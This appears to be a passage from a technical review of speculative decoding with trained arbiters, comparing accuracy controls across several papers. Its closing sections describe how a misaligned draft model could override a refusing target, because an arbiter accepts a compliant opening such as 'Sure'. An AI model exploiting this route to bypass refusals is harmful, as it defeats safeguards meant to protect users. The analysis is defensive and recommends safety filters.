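To rule out extra computation as the cause of a gain, researchers can give the target the same amount of computation, for example by having it write several answers and choose among them. The experiments on guided speculative inference included this control, and the gain over the large model disappeared on average. Liao and colleagues gave extra samples only to the draft. The CoSpec experiments included a larger 8B draft as a control for computation, but used it with exact verification, which can't raise accuracy whatever the draft's size. A fair control would let the target make two attempts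 and have the trained arbiter choose between them.

*Beyond the Target* reports a control in which the target, Qwen3-32B, was trained on the same problems as the arbiter. The trained target scored 88.2% on GSM8K, the same as CoSpec, so the training signal could account for the whole gain on mathematics. On HumanEval, however, the trained target fell to 86.6%, while CoSpec rose to 92.1%. Choosing between two existing candidates seems to preserve coding ability better than training the target on mathematics.

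Other experiments also suggest that accuracy depends on the arbiter. Liao and colleagues compared five acceptance rules that used similar amounts of compute, and the least accurate was the one that mixed the draft and target at a constant rate, ignoring the rewards. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* found that AutoJudge beat exact verification on the MATH benchmark over a wide range of settings. When its experiments varied only the mixture of mathematics and code in the judge's training data, the judge trained mostly on mathematics did better on every test, including a coding one.

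Checking whether the draft's own knowledge matters requires the swap test, which changes the draft while keeping the target and the arbiter fixed. The CoSpec experiments did not include this test, but the reward-guided experiments effectively did, because they paired the 72B target with two drafts and two reward models. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks at the usual threshold of 0.7. The target alone scored 71.8.

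| Reward model | 1.5B draft | 7B draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| 7B | 71.9 | 72.7 |

Replacing the draft changed the average by 1.9 points under the weaker reward model and by 0.8 under the stronger one. A stronger reward model catches more of a weak draft's mistakes, so the choice of draft matters less. With the weaker draft and the weaker reward model, the system did worse than the target alone.

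The draft's knowledge probably does play some part. On a set of Chinese middle-school problems, a 1.5B draft scored 75.2%, its 7B target 72.3% and the reward-guided combination 78.2%. CoSpec's results are harder to interpret because, although the draft solved problems that the target missed, a second run of the target at a higher temperature would probably have solved some of them too. The forced-token experiment has the same weakness, because changing any token can change the rest of an answer. The arbiter's success at choosing the better branch shows that the differences were partly predictable, but it may have relied on its training as well as on the draft's proposal.

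None of these papers reports an experiment that replaces the draft's token at each disagreement with the target's own second choice and trains a new arbiter on those pairs in the same way. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain would come from the arbiter, and the small model would contribute only speed. The results so far show that a trained selector can improve a strong model when it has alternatives to choose from, and that a weak model can supply those alternatives with little compute. They don't justify the broader claim that weak models improve strong ones.

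### A third source of control

In these systems, the draft model supplies candidates, the target model supplies alternatives, and a third model or classifier chooses between them. Replacing that third component can change the answer even if the draft and target stay the same.

Under the formula for judge-based rules in *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding*, when the draft gives a token a higher probability than the target does, the output uses the draft's probability if the judge accepts the token and the target's if the judge rejects it. In Setting A, with a misaligned draft and a refusing target, the reply opens with "Sure" 80% of the time if the judge accepts the word and 20% if it rejects it. "Sure" is neither a factual nor a mathematical error, so a judge trained to spot those errors would probably accept it.

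The developers of these systems measured accuracy, speed and sometimes general answer quality, but reported no tests of refusals or jailbreaks. This omission matters because accepting more drafted tokens has weakened security under simpler relaxed rules. *Beyond the Target* recommends keeping external safety filters or training the arbiter for safety, especially when the draft and target differ in how safely they behave.

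CoSpec reports that when both branches led to a correct answer, its arbiter chose the draft's branch 82% of the time. Its training encourages this, because the reward for a correct answer is higher when the system keeps more drafted tokens. A harmful request has no correct answer of the kind the arbiter learned to predict. If the arbiter favors the draft there too, a draft that complies would usually override a target that would have refused.
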